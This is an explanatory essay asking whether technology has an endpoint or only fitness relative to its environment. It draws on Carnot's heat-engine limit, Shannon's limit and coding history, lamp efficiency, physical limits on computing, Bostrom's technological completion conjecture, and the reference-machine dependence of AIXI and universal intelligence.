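# Does technological capability have an endpoint, or only fitness relative to an environment?

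## What would it mean for technology to have an endpoint?

Technological capability is what a system can do at a stated task, under stated conditions and at a stated cost. It has risen for centuries in many fields, and very quickly in artificial intelligence since the early 2010s. People who study this rise disagree about whether it leads to an endpoint. Some think technologies approach a final state that physics or mathematics fixes in advance. Others think a technology, like an organism, can only do better or worse in its current environment, so there is no final state for it to approach.

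Both views have explicit defenders in AI. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in "Universal AI", a mathematically defined agent that earns the highest possible average reward across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, argued the opposite in 2017. "There is no ladder of intelligence," Kelly wrote in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a post on his blog The Technium, because thinking comes in many kinds and a mind built to excel at some of them gives up something in others.

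Side by side, the two statements look like a flat contradiction. They aren't quite one, because "endpoint" can mean several different things.

### Two models of progress

In the directed-ascent model, technological progress is movement toward a target endpoint, a final state that development tends toward from many different starting points. In the selection model, progress is the spread of whatever performs better in the current environment, with no further goal. The environment is everything that determines how well a system performs: the tasks people give it, its users, its costs, the rules it operates under and its competitors.

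The selection model borrows its central quantity, fitness, from biology. Fitness is how fast a variant spreads compared with its competitors in a given environment. Suppose one engine in a hundred is of a new design, and the ratio of new-design to old-design engines grows by 10% a year. The new design will be in the majority in the forty-ninth year. This calculation needs only the two designs and the conditions under which people choose between them, and makes no reference to a best possible engine.

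The selection model allows for progress. The philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguishes teleological progress, which is coming closer to a goal, from pragmatic progress, which is solving some of the problems of one's present state, and argues that science progresses in the pragmatic sense. Ilkka Niiniluoto's encyclopedia entry *Scientific Progress* (2002) gives more everyday examples. Someone who wants to get as far as possible from Helsinki measures success by the distance from Helsinki, while someone who wants to get to San Francisco measures the distance still to go. A pianist can get better every year without being compared to a Perfect Pianist. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn likewise wanted to understand science as evolution from what we know, and gave up the idea of one true account of nature that science is approaching.

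Niiniluoto points out that distance from the start and distance to the destination determine each other only when a single road connects the two. A chart of how much AI systems have improved since 2020 measures distance from the start. Using it to forecast how much improvement remains requires assuming both a destination and a single road to it.

### Four claims that travel together

People who say that technology has an endpoint may be asserting any of the following:

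1. An upper limit exists, that is, a level of performance that nothing can exceed on a given task.
2. Some system can reach that limit.
3. Development tends toward the limit.
4. The limit is the same in every environment.

Each of these can be true while the next one is false. The speed of light limits how fast a spacecraft can travel, but no spacecraft can reach that speed. A very short program can play noughts and crosses perfectly, but a toy maker whose customers are six years old has good reason to sell one that sometimes loses, so the market for such toys does not tend toward perfect play. Builders of large power stations do try to approach the thermodynamic limit on how much heat they can turn into work, but that limit is lower beside a warm sea than beside a cold one.

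The list isn't a strict ladder, though, because development can tend toward a limit that it never reaches. *Scientific Progress* distinguishes goals that are merely unreachable from goals that are utopian. Moral perfection is unreachable, but people can get closer to it, and it can guide what they do. Walking to the moon is utopian, because no amount of walking brings anyone closer. The philosopher Larry Laudan held that a rational goal must be one we can reach and recognise on arrival. Niiniluoto finds this too strict and asks only for reasonable indicators of progress. That seems right, and it means that the directed-ascent model can hold even if its endpoint is out of reach, as long as development tends toward it.

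Separating the claims narrows the opening disagreement. Genewein and colleagues say that no computer can run universal AI and that real systems can only approximate it from below. They also say that universal AI earns the highest average reward across environments, but not the highest reward in every one. Kelly writes in The Technium that every dimension of thinking is finite. Both sides therefore accept limits, but they disagree about whether the many kinds of performance can be combined into one scale. Neither position establishes the claim a forecaster would most like to have, that AI development tends toward anything.

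### Three kinds of environment

The selection model also needs taking apart, because "no final state exists" follows from it only in some environments.

The standard tool is the fitness landscape, which the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932. It arranges every possible design on a map, with similar designs close together, and the height at each point is the fitness of the design there. If new variants differ only slightly from old ones, and the fitter ones spread, the population moves uphill. It stops at a local peak, a design that no small change improves, even if a much higher peak lies across a valley.

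If the environment stays fixed and the fitness landscape has a single peak, selection leads every population to the same design, wherever it starts. That design is a target endpoint, and the two models make the same predictions in this case. If the landscape instead has many peaks, there are many possible final states, and the one a population reaches depends on its history.

When the environment changes, the fitness peaks move. Biologists who study bacteria under a rotating series of antibiotics speak of a fitness "seascape" because a strain that does well against one drug may do badly against the next. Whether the population ever stops adapting depends on whether the environment settles down. Even if performance on particular tasks has fixed upper limits, the population may never stop adapting, because the tasks that affect fitness keep changing.

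The hardest case is an environment made up of rivals, where a design's fitness depends on which other designs are in use and shifts as that mix changes. Genewein and colleagues point to cyber-defence, where cheaper and more available AI gives both attackers and defenders a reason to use much more of it. A defence that was excellent against last year's attacks can be worthless now, even if it hasn't changed. Rivalry can produce endless cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but some contests settle on a strategy that no newcomer can displace. Those contests have a resting state, though not every starting point necessarily leads to it.

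The selection model is compatible with an endpoint in some environments and not in others. Anyone who uses it to argue that technology has no final state therefore needs to explain which kind of environment technology is in.

### A limit that is exact and conditional

Heat engines show how an upper limit behaves when conditions change, and they have the advantage that the physics is settled.

By the 1820s engineers had improved the fuel economy of steam engines about tenfold in fifty years, and people wondered whether this could go on. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot asked in *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire* whether the possible improvements "have an assignable limit". An engine produces work by letting heat pass from something hot, such as a furnace, to something cold, such as the water in a condenser. Carnot imagined an ideal engine that wastes nothing and can therefore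 run equally well in reverse, using work to carry heat back from the cold side to the hot. If someone built a better engine, part of its output could drive the ideal engine backward and return all the heat to the furnace. The rest of its output would be work done without burning fuel, and this could continue forever. Carnot took this to be impossible and concluded that the two temperatures alone set the maximum work an engine can get from a given amount of heat, whether it runs on steam, air or alcohol vapour.

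Carnot still thought of heat as an indestructible fluid, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson later repaired the theory. In its modern form the result is one line:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

with both temperatures in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. For an engine working between 600 K and 300 K this gives 1 − 300/600, or 50%. At least half of the heat has to go down the cold side, whatever anyone invents. Raise the hot side to 900 K and the formula gives 1 − 300/900, or about 67%.

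Both numbers are exact, but each applies only to the temperatures used to calculate it. An engineer who called 50% the final limit in the first case would be right about every engine working between those temperatures but wrong about engines in general. In the first commercial nuclear power stations, for example, the fuel could not run hotter than about 450 °C because its metal cladding would melt, and the stations turned about 23% of their heat into work. Metallurgists later developed alloys that allowed 640 °C and an efficiency of about 41%, with no change in the laws of thermodynamics.

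A believer in endpoints can correctly reply that no choice of temperatures takes an engine past 100% efficiency, so 100% bounds the whole family of limits in every environment. But this establishes only that a limit exists. Whether anyone keeps raising the furnace temperature depends on the cost of fuel and of alloys that can withstand the heat, which are part of the environment.

The most efficient engine also differs from the one people want. The ideal engine reaches its maximum efficiency only by passing heat infinitely slowly, so it delivers no power. In a standard simplified model, an engine tuned for the most power has an efficiency of 1 minus the square root of the ratio of cold to hot temperature. This is about 29% for the 600 K engine and 42% for the 900 K one, well short of their limits. Buyers' choices also depended on their circumstances. The tin mines of Cornwall had to bring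 in coal by sea, and Cornish engineers became famous for engines that used little of it. Coal mines could burn waste coal that nobody would buy, so fuel economy hardly mattered there. Carnot noted that some high-pressure engines released their steam into the air, which was wasteful but suited places with little cold water. Railway locomotives worked the same way, and the traditional kind turned only about 4% of their heat into work. They were further from the thermodynamic limit than a good Cornish pumping engine, but better suited to pulling trains.

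The dispute about endpoints is therefore partly about whether conditions stay fixed. Definitions of advanced AI have the same problem. Genewein and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) for a system at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI (artificial superintelligence) for one that outperforms large groups of experts at virtually everything. But people become more capable with better tools, so the human benchmark moves. In the extreme case, humans could match any ASI by building one and using it. To keep the benchmark fixed, Genewein and colleagues compare ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

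### Why a forecaster has to choose

AI systems in late 2026 can do work that recently took expert teams. Genewein and colleagues' examples include porting a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, finding nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafting patches, and proving that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe a fluid under an outside force, can break down in finite time. The same systems still struggle to learn continually after training, handle very long inputs and plan robustly.

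The inputs to this progress are growing fast. Each year, computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by about 3. Multiplied together and rounded down, these give a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a factor of ten billion if it lasted a decade. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how that would translate into capability, or when growth would start to level off.

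The choice of model affects how a forecaster interprets a flattening curve. On the directed-ascent model, the forecaster asks how far away the limit is and how quickly systems are closing the gap, and takes the flattening as a sign that they are getting close. On the selection model, it might only mean that users have stopped paying for gains on that task and developers have moved to another one. Suppose engines working between 600 K and 300 K reach an efficiency of 45%. The limit at those temperatures is 50%, so the sensible prediction is that progress is nearly over. That prediction will hold until somebody works out how to run the furnace at 900 K, which raises the limit and leaves about 22 percentage points still to gain.

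## Do the laws of physics set an endpoint?

The limit on heat engines applies to one quantity in one kind of machine, while an endpoint for technology as a whole would have to cover everything machines can do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known argument for such an endpoint.

### The technological completion conjecture

*The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints.

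The conjecture is about capabilities, so it doesn't require anyone to build every possible machine, which would be impossible. There are more than 10^300 different programs just a thousand bits long, and only around 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so most of those programs will never exist. But anyone with a general-purpose computer has the capability to run any of them. The conjecture is also limited to "important" and "basic" capabilities, although Bostrom doesn't define either word.

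Later paraphrases are looser. In a 2014 talk, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, Bostrom said that "all possible general useful technologies will be developed" unless civilisation collapses. This replaces capabilities with technologies and makes the condition easier to meet, since a civilisation could give up research without collapsing. The EA Forum wiki entry *Technological completion conjecture* at first kept the phrase "important basic capabilities", but a later edit widened it to all capabilities that the laws of physics allow. The wider version is much easier to doubt because it includes capabilities that nobody will ever have a reason to want.

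Bostrom calls the end state of this process technological maturity, meaning capabilities close to the feasible maximum. The 2014 talk places civilisations on a single axis of economic and technological capacity and treats the present human condition as only temporarily stable. Over a long enough time, a civilisation either falls into extinction or rises toward maturity. Maturity is therefore a target endpoint, because development tends toward it from many starting points.

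Two civilisations could reach this endpoint, with all the same capabilities, and still have almost no machines in common, because, as Bostrom points out, obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it. The directed-ascent model could therefore be right about what a civilisation can do while the selection model is right about what it builds.

### What the argument needs

Bostrom supports the conjecture with an analogy. Picture a large but finite box that represents all the basic capabilities some possible technology could provide, and sand that represents research effort. Where people pour the sand determines which parts fill first, but if they keep pouring, the whole box fills. The argument needs four premises:

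1. The box is finite.
2. People keep pouring.
3. No part of the box is impossible to reach.
4. Some sand eventually goes everywhere.

Bostrom assumes the box is finite. Physical limits restrict how well a machine can do a given task, but they don't obviously restrict how many tasks there are. New technologies create new tasks, such as detecting computer-generated video. A defender can answer that detecting fake video is just an application of a more basic capability, such as image analysis. If so, the size of the box depends on how coarsely one sorts capabilities, and Bostrom gives no rule for sorting them.

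Technological development might stop because nobody is left to continue it. Bostrom thinks it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster (human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) below 25%. This risk makes the endpoint less likely, but it doesn't refute the conjecture, which assumes that development continues. People might also decide to stop. Bostrom doubts that such a decision could last, because it would have to bind every country and underground movement for tens of thousands of years. This is a good argument against a halt to all technology, but a weaker one against a lasting ban on one particular capability, and a single permanent exception would make the conjecture false.

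Some capabilities may be too hard to develop. Trial and error won't produce a system that is enormously complex and intolerant of error if engineers can't test its parts separately. Bostrom argues that such barriers could keep humanity from ever reaching a "posthuman" condition only if they blocked biotechnology, nanotechnology, AI and every other route. The completion conjecture, in the same paper, is more vulnerable because it covers *all* important basic capabilities and fails if even one is permanently out of reach. Bostrom acknowledges that it could be false for this reason. Very capable AI would reduce this worry but not remove it. Genewein and colleagues caution that even ASI would not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it could cure ageing or build a structure that captures a star's entire output.

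Bostrom has a better reply to the remaining problem, neglect. Better instruments and general understanding can make a neglected technology so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough. The codes described below are an example, since engineers ignored one of the best designs for three decades, until computers were powerful enough to make it practical.

Critics find this picture too deterministic. Cremer and Kemp (2024) say an influential approach to existential risk has "an apparent commitment to technological determinism". Bostrom rejects strong determinism and allows that a rerun of history might have produced no Industrial Revolution. But his view is still deterministic about the final list of capabilities, and an analogy with sand is weak support for such a strong claim.

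### Error-correcting codes

The conjecture is too broad to test directly, but some technologies have a known limit, and their history shows what engineers do when they get close to one.

Anyone who sends data through a noisy channel has to add some redundancy so that the receiver can repair errors. Sending every bit three times and taking a majority vote works, but it cuts the speed to a third. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that there is a maximum rate for reliable communication. For the standard model of a channel with random background noise, it is:

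maximum rate = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

With a bandwidth of 1 MHz and a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, Shannon's limit is 1 million × log₂ 16, or 4 million bits per second. Some code can make errors as rare as the user likes at any rate below that limit, but no code can do so above it. Shannon showed that a long code chosen at random would very probably work, but not how to decode it in practice. The obvious method is to compare the received signal with every possible message, which takes about 10^30 comparisons for messages of only 100 bits.

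Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, trace how engineers closed the gap, measured in decibels (dB) of signal power above the theoretical minimum. In one standard case, transmission without a code needs about 7.8 dB extra, or six times the minimum power. For the first couple of decades, most researchers worked on algebraic codes, designed so that any two valid messages would differ in as many places as possible. These codes were good at correcting errors, but this approach turned out not to be the way to reach Shannon's limit.

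In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima introduced turbo codes, which encode the same data twice, the second time in a scrambled order. Two decoders then take turns, each passing the other the new information it has extracted about each bit. The original turbo code came within about 0.7 dB of the Shannon limit, meaning it needed about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum.

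Robert Gallager had already developed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes by the early 1960s. In an LDPC code, each bit is in only a few checks, such as "these six bits must contain an even number of ones", and the decoder passes estimates back and forth between bits and checks until they agree. This took far more computation than the machines of the time could handle, and researchers largely forgot the idea for more than 30 years. They revived it in the mid-1990s and then made quick progress. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed an LDPC code with a theoretical threshold only 0.0045 dB from the Shannon limit, which means it needs about 0.1% more power than the minimum. That figure assumes extremely long blocks of data and a great deal of decoding. In simulation, a related design with blocks of ten million bits came within 0.040 dB of the limit, or about 1%.

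This is one of the best cases for the directed-ascent model. The target was known in advance, and separate lines of work reached it by different routes. But few technologies have such a clear goal. The researchers were aiming at a published number, and each decibel was useful on a deep-space link, where transmitter power is scarce.

Once several codes were close to the limit, engineers had to choose between them on other grounds. Polar codes were the first proven to reach the limit as blocks grow without bound, but they fall well short of it at practical lengths. According to *Long Polar vs. LDPC Codes under Complexity-Constrained Decoding* (2025), they entered the 5G mobile standard because later techniques made them work well with short blocks. So 5G uses polar codes for short control messages and LDPC codes for data. Longer blocks make a link more reliable but increase delay, according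 to *6G* (2024), a survey of the next mobile standard.

In *Towards a Unified Coding Scheme for 6G*, Bezner, Cil and colleagues (2026) write that error-correcting strength alone is "no longer the main figure of merit". They expect that 6G codes will have to be ten times as energy-efficient as 5G codes and decode in under a millisecond. Because such requirements conflict, they look for an acceptable compromise, and they would give up some raw performance for a single family of codes that is cheaper to develop and maintain. Engineers therefore cannot rank whole designs by a limit on one quantity, even a limit they have practically reached.

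Communication technology also kept improving after it reached the limit. *Has The Physical Layer Matured?* (Shafi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports field measurements of 5G cells that run close to their theoretical capacity, after allowing for overheads such as control signals. Refining a single link now brings only small gains. Adding antennas brings much larger ones, because a base station can then send several streams of data at once over the same frequencies. In a 100 MHz channel, going from four streams to eight raises the peak rate from 2.72 to 5.43 gigabits per second. Shannon's theorem still holds, but engineers have raised the limit by changing the channel it applies to, much as a hotter furnace raises the limit on an engine's efficiency.

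Defenders of an endpoint can say that antennas have limits too and that some outermost limit must enclose all the others, and they are probably right. But a forecaster who watched codes approach Shannon's limit in 2001 would have learned almost nothing about how far away that outermost limit was.

### Lighting

The limit on a lamp's efficiency is defined partly by its user, because the lumen, the unit of visible light, weights each wavelength by how sensitive the human eye is to it. By international definition, one watt of green light with a wavelength of about 555 nanometres is 683 lumens, and this is almost exactly the colour that an eye adapted to daylight sees best. A lamp that turned all its power into that colour would therefore produce 683 lumens per watt, the highest possible value.

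Few people want green light at home, and white light has a lower limit than green because it has to include red and blue, which the eye sees less well. The physicist Tom Murphy calculated in 2012 that ideal white light gives between 250 and 370 lumens per watt, depending mainly on how much of the faint red and violet ends of the spectrum the user is willing to lose. The best lamp is different where colour hardly matters. Many towns lit their roads with low-pressure sodium lamps, which were very efficient but made almost everything look orange or grey. The lumen is the wrong unit for a greenhouse, because plants don't respond to light as eyes do.

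For a given viewer and colour quality, the limit on a lamp's efficiency is firm. Whether anyone will reach it depends on cost. A traditional 60-watt bulb gives about 800 lumens. A very good LED lamp, at 200 lumens per watt, needs 4 watts for the same light, and an ideal white lamp, at 350, would need about 2.3. Switching from the traditional bulb to the LED saves 56 watts, while going from the LED to the ideal lamp would save only another 1.7. At 1,000 hours a year and 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that further saving would be worth 34 cents a year per lamp to a household.

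Defenders can reply that cheaper manufacturing may eventually deliver the last gains at no extra cost, and that small savings add up across billions of lamps. They can also reply that the conjecture doesn't require perfect lamps, because the basic capability is lighting a room, which people have been able to do for a long time. The second reply protects the conjecture, but we could then infer little from it about how good any particular technology will become.

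### Physical limits on computing

The limits on computing are much further away than those on codes or lamps.

| Limit | What it restricts | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Landauer (1961) | Heat released by erasing one bit | At least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature |
| Bremermann (1962) | Processing speed of a given mass | About 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second per kilogram |
| Bekenstein (1981) | Information in a region of given size and energy | About 2.6 × 10⁴² bits for 1 kg within a 10 cm radius |
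| Speed of light | How fast parts of a computer can exchange signals | 30 cm per nanosecond |

Landauer's bound is the most relevant to present engineering, because energy and heat limit what chips can do. Erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature in kelvin. At 300 K this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

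Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ sixteen-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is about 240 million times Landauer's bound for erasing one bit. This overstates the gap, because a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the gap is a factor of about 240,000, which leaves room for nearly eighteen doublings of efficiency.

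The limit for today's kind of chip is much closer. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that processors built from conventional transistors could become only about 200 times more efficient than those of the time, which is between seven and eight doublings. Getting from there to Landauer's bound would require a different kind of hardware.

Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, and Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can in principle do any calculation reversibly, without erasing anything. Such a machine could go below the bound, but it would need extra memory and would have to run slowly to save the energy. Cooling an ordinary computer lowers the bound itself, but on Earth this saves no energy overall, because even an ideal refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the colder chip saves.

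Bremermann's limit is even further from anything an engineer could use. A kilogram of matter computing at that rate would have to use all its mass-energy for computation, which would make it more like a hydrogen bomb than a conventional computer. The limits also trade off against each other. A bigger computer can hold more information, but signals take longer to cross it, so no single machine is best in every respect.

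These figures show that upper limits exist, but give no reason to think development will come near them. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite natural systems, frictions usually slow explosive growth long before it reaches its mathematical extreme. For chips, the friction might be the price of a factory or electricity, and progress could level off permanently with most of the physically possible improvement still unachieved.

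### Capabilities that nobody wants

Bostrom notes that the conjecture could also be false if people never make the effort to develop a capability that is possible and affordable. The conjecture covers only important capabilities, so one could defend it by saying that a capability nobody ever wants isn't important. But if "important" just means that someone will eventually want the capability enough to develop it, the conjecture is close to true by definition, and Bostrom insists that it isn't a tautology. If importance doesn't depend on demand, counterexamples become possible. New antibiotics are important by almost any standard, but many drug companies have stopped looking for them, partly because doctors keep new ones in reserve and sales are low.

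Bostrom would ask whether such doubts are about feasibility or only about timing. Someone who thinks a technology won't arrive in 50 years may be less sure that it won't arrive in 10,000. Bostrom also argues that the distant future can be easier to predict than the near future, just as we may not know where a traveller will be after one hour but know that she will have arrived after five. This analogy assumes that the traveller has a destination, and whether technology has one is the point in dispute. The conjecture also sets no deadline, so no delay can refute it, and it is of little help in forecasting the next decade.

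Physics strongly supports one part of the directed-ascent model, the claim that growth has to stop. *The future of growth* quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who considers a world economy that keeps doubling every fifteen years for ten thousand years. That is 667 doublings, or growth by a factor of about 10^200, which is far more than the number of atoms available to build with. But an end to growth need not be a final state. Bostrom observes that a closed system with finitely many possible states must either settle into one of them or start repeating itself. An economy that had stopped growing could keep replacing its machines and eventually return to designs it had abandoned.

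## Is there a theoretical maximum of intelligence?

Physical limits cap the number of operations a computer can perform, but they don't determine how much intelligence those operations can produce. The strongest formal argument for an endpoint defines intelligence as a numerical score and describes an agent with the highest possible score. It doesn't account for how much computation that agent would need.

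### A number for intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, surveyed definitions from psychology and AI and condensed them into a single definition, that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their theory, an agent is any rule for choosing actions, and an environment is any process that returns an observation and a reward after each action. Chess is an environment in this sense, with moves as actions, the opponent's replies as observations and a reward for winning. A stock market is also one if a computer could simulate it.

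An agent's score is a weighted sum of its results in every computable environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it on some fixed general-purpose computer, the reference machine.
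- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit halves it, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts 1,024 times less.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments. One rewards pressing a left button and has a 3-bit program, while the other rewards pressing a right button and has a 5-bit program. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that always presses left gets a reward of 1 in the left environment and 0 in the right one, so it scores 0.125. An agent that always presses right scores 0.031. A learner that tries both buttons and sticks with the one that is rewarded might get 0.9 in each environment, for a score of 0.9 × (1/8 + 1/32), or 0.141.

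The measure gives higher scores to agents that do well in a wide range of environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher.

Infinitely many environments cannot all have the same weight, so some must count for more. Legg and Hutter favour simple ones by appeal to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. On an intelligence test, for example, the correct continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though there is a polynomial that fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification as a basis for defining intelligence. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, treats reward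 maximisation as one of six candidate definitions of intelligence and prefers a definition that combines predicting the future with benefiting from the predictions.

### How AIXI predicts and plans

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the agent with the highest possible score. It works in a cycle:

1. AIXI starts with every computable environment as a hypothesis, and gives each one the weight 2^(−K(μ)).
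2. After each observation, it multiplies the weight of every hypothesis by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that observation, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. It goes through every sequence of actions it could take and every way the environments might respond, and works out the expected reward. In doing so it assumes that it will also choose the best action at each later step, given what it will have learned by then.
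4. It takes the first action of the best plan, observes what happens and goes back to step 2.

A coin game shows the prediction step. Someone tosses two coins each round, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. Suppose an agent assigns a 90% probability to both coins being fair and 10% to both being double-headed. Its best first guess is one head, which has a 45% chance of winning, against about 33% for two heads. If the first three rounds all come up two heads, the probability that the coins are double-headed rises to 88%. The best guess is now two heads, which has a 91% chance of winning.

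Planning matters when the best long-term action gives no immediate reward. In an example from Legg and Hutter, an agent at a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward or climb up for no reward. Sliding down on the next turn gives sixteen times the reward for resting. The agent must look two steps ahead to choose climbing, and if it looks only one step ahead, it rests forever. AIXI looks as far ahead as the rewards go. It needs no separate instruction to explore, because an unfamiliar action has a high expected reward whenever the agent is likely to learn something useful from it.

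### The best average agent

AIXI achieves the maximum score almost by definition. Υ is the reward an agent can expect if its environment is drawn at random with these weights, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise that expectation. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves that the two kinds of optimality coincide and notes that this is not surprising.

According to Genewein and colleagues, no other method makes fewer mistakes than the one used in the prediction step, on average over all computable environments, with simple ones again counting for more. This limits how much any system can learn from a given amount of data.

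In a particular environment, though, AIXI can lose to much simpler agents. Hutter points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that an agent whose initial assumptions are closer to the truth about its environment will beat AIXI there but probably do worse elsewhere. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a self-driving car. Nobody would want to ride in one that AIXI drove, because AIXI would start out knowing nothing about roads, but Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI at almost anything else.

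On Legg and Hutter's account, intelligence is doing what is likely to succeed given what one knows, so a foolish agent can still win. They imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each in turn, "Yes or No?" He hands over the note if the player answers yes and keeps it if the player answers no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player is answering yes every time, but this time the man will shoot anyone who says yes. A player who had not noticed the pattern might answer no and survive, but Legg and Hutter still call yes the more intelligent answer.

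### Universal AI as the end of a continuum

Legg and Hutter also co-wrote the Google DeepMind report that calls universal AI the endpoint of machine intelligence. Genewein and colleagues put human-level AI, superintelligence and AIXI on a single scale of universal intelligence. Forecasters can then reason about superintelligence both by extrapolating up from today's systems and by working down from the theoretical maximum. The scale has no obvious gap, because some algorithms approximate AIXI and are guaranteed to improve with more computation. However, brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computation for each equal step up the scale.

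Genewein and colleagues also give a reason to think that AI development might move in this direction. A large model that learns to predict text from across the internet is in effect learning to compress it, which can be seen as a limited approximation of AIXI's prediction step. Planning and search could then supply the rest. If this is right, the usual way of building AI is moving toward AIXI, though still far from it. They call such arguments neither complete nor conclusive, and acknowledge that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

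They use the score only to give their informal definitions some grounding, not as a literal measure. They also concede that average performance over all computable worlds may be the wrong measure for systems that have to be useful in ours. The measure could count only tasks that people care about, now or in future, but a strict restriction of this kind would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. On any fixed set of benchmarks, a specialised algorithm may do better than AIXI even with the same training data. AIXI is guaranteed to overtake it only as the set of tasks grows toward all computable ones.

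This last point weakens the case for a target endpoint. Developers improve their systems on the tasks that people pay for, and the theory doesn't imply that those tasks will expand to include every computable task.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it, so an environment's complexity depends on the reference machine. For many purposes this hardly matters, because any general-purpose computer can imitate any other using a translation program. Changing machines therefore alters every complexity by at most the length of the translator. For a system that only predicts, the change adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

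A fixed number of bits changes an environment's weight by a fixed factor, but that factor can be large. A 20-bit translator can change the weight by a factor of about a million. The table gives the scores of the three button-pressing agents on three reference machines that differ only in the lengths of their programs for the left and right environments.

| Agent | Left 3 bits, right 5 | Left 5 bits, right 3 | Left 1 bit, right 11 |
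|---|---|---|---|
| Always left | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.500 |
| Always right | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0.0005 |
| Learner | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.450 |

Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for very capable agents as long as the machines were simple. The learner wins on the first two machines in the table, which fits this expectation, but on the third it loses to an agent that can only press left.

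In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) showed that a bad choice of reference machine can make AIXI follow any computable policy, meaning any rule for acting that a computer could follow, as long as the policy's expected reward isn't too low. Their argument uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the policy, but gives no reward after the first deviation. On some reference machines, the program for this environment is so short that AIXI starts out almost certain of being in it. If the initial weight is 99%, the agent expects a reward of at most 0.01 from any deviation, so it follows the policy for as long as it expects more than that from doing so.

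Experience never corrects this mistake, because an agent that always obeys sees exactly what it would see in a normal environment, so the weight stays at 99%. A bad reference machine therefore does more harm to an agent than to a predictor, since a predictor finds out what happened whatever it predicted, while an agent never finds out what would have happened if it had acted differently. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it guesses correctly. AIXI can get stuck following a policy that gets only every third bit right, which is worse than guessing at random.

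It follows that an AIXI built on one machine can have nearly the lowest possible intelligence when measured on another, and that on some machine the policy of doing nothing has nearly the highest. Hutter invented AIXI, yet he and Leike conclude that it is a "relative theory".

Pareto optimality does not let us rank agents without weighting the environments. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one, and a policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter proved that every other policy is too, so the best chess program and one that resigns on its first move both qualify. For any two policies that act differently in some situation, there is a computable environment that leads to that situation and then gives full reward forever for the first policy's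 choice and nothing for the second's. Another environment does the reverse, so neither policy dominates the other.

### Natural machines and forced exploration

It is hard to say what makes a reference machine reasonable. A reasonable choice might exclude all these contrived cases, such as the computer with a special short program for punishing disobedience. The physicist Markus Müller tried to find a natural weighting of universal machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and proved that the weighting he was looking for doesn't exist.

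Another suggestion is to allow only machines that need short translators to and from some standard machine, but choosing the standard machine raises the same problem. The restriction also excludes fewer machines than one might hope. Leike and Hutter calculate that a machine that makes AIXI follow any given policy with an expected reward above a thousandth of the maximum needs at most ten extra bits to imitate the standard machine. The length of the translator in the other direction depends partly on the policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a very short description.

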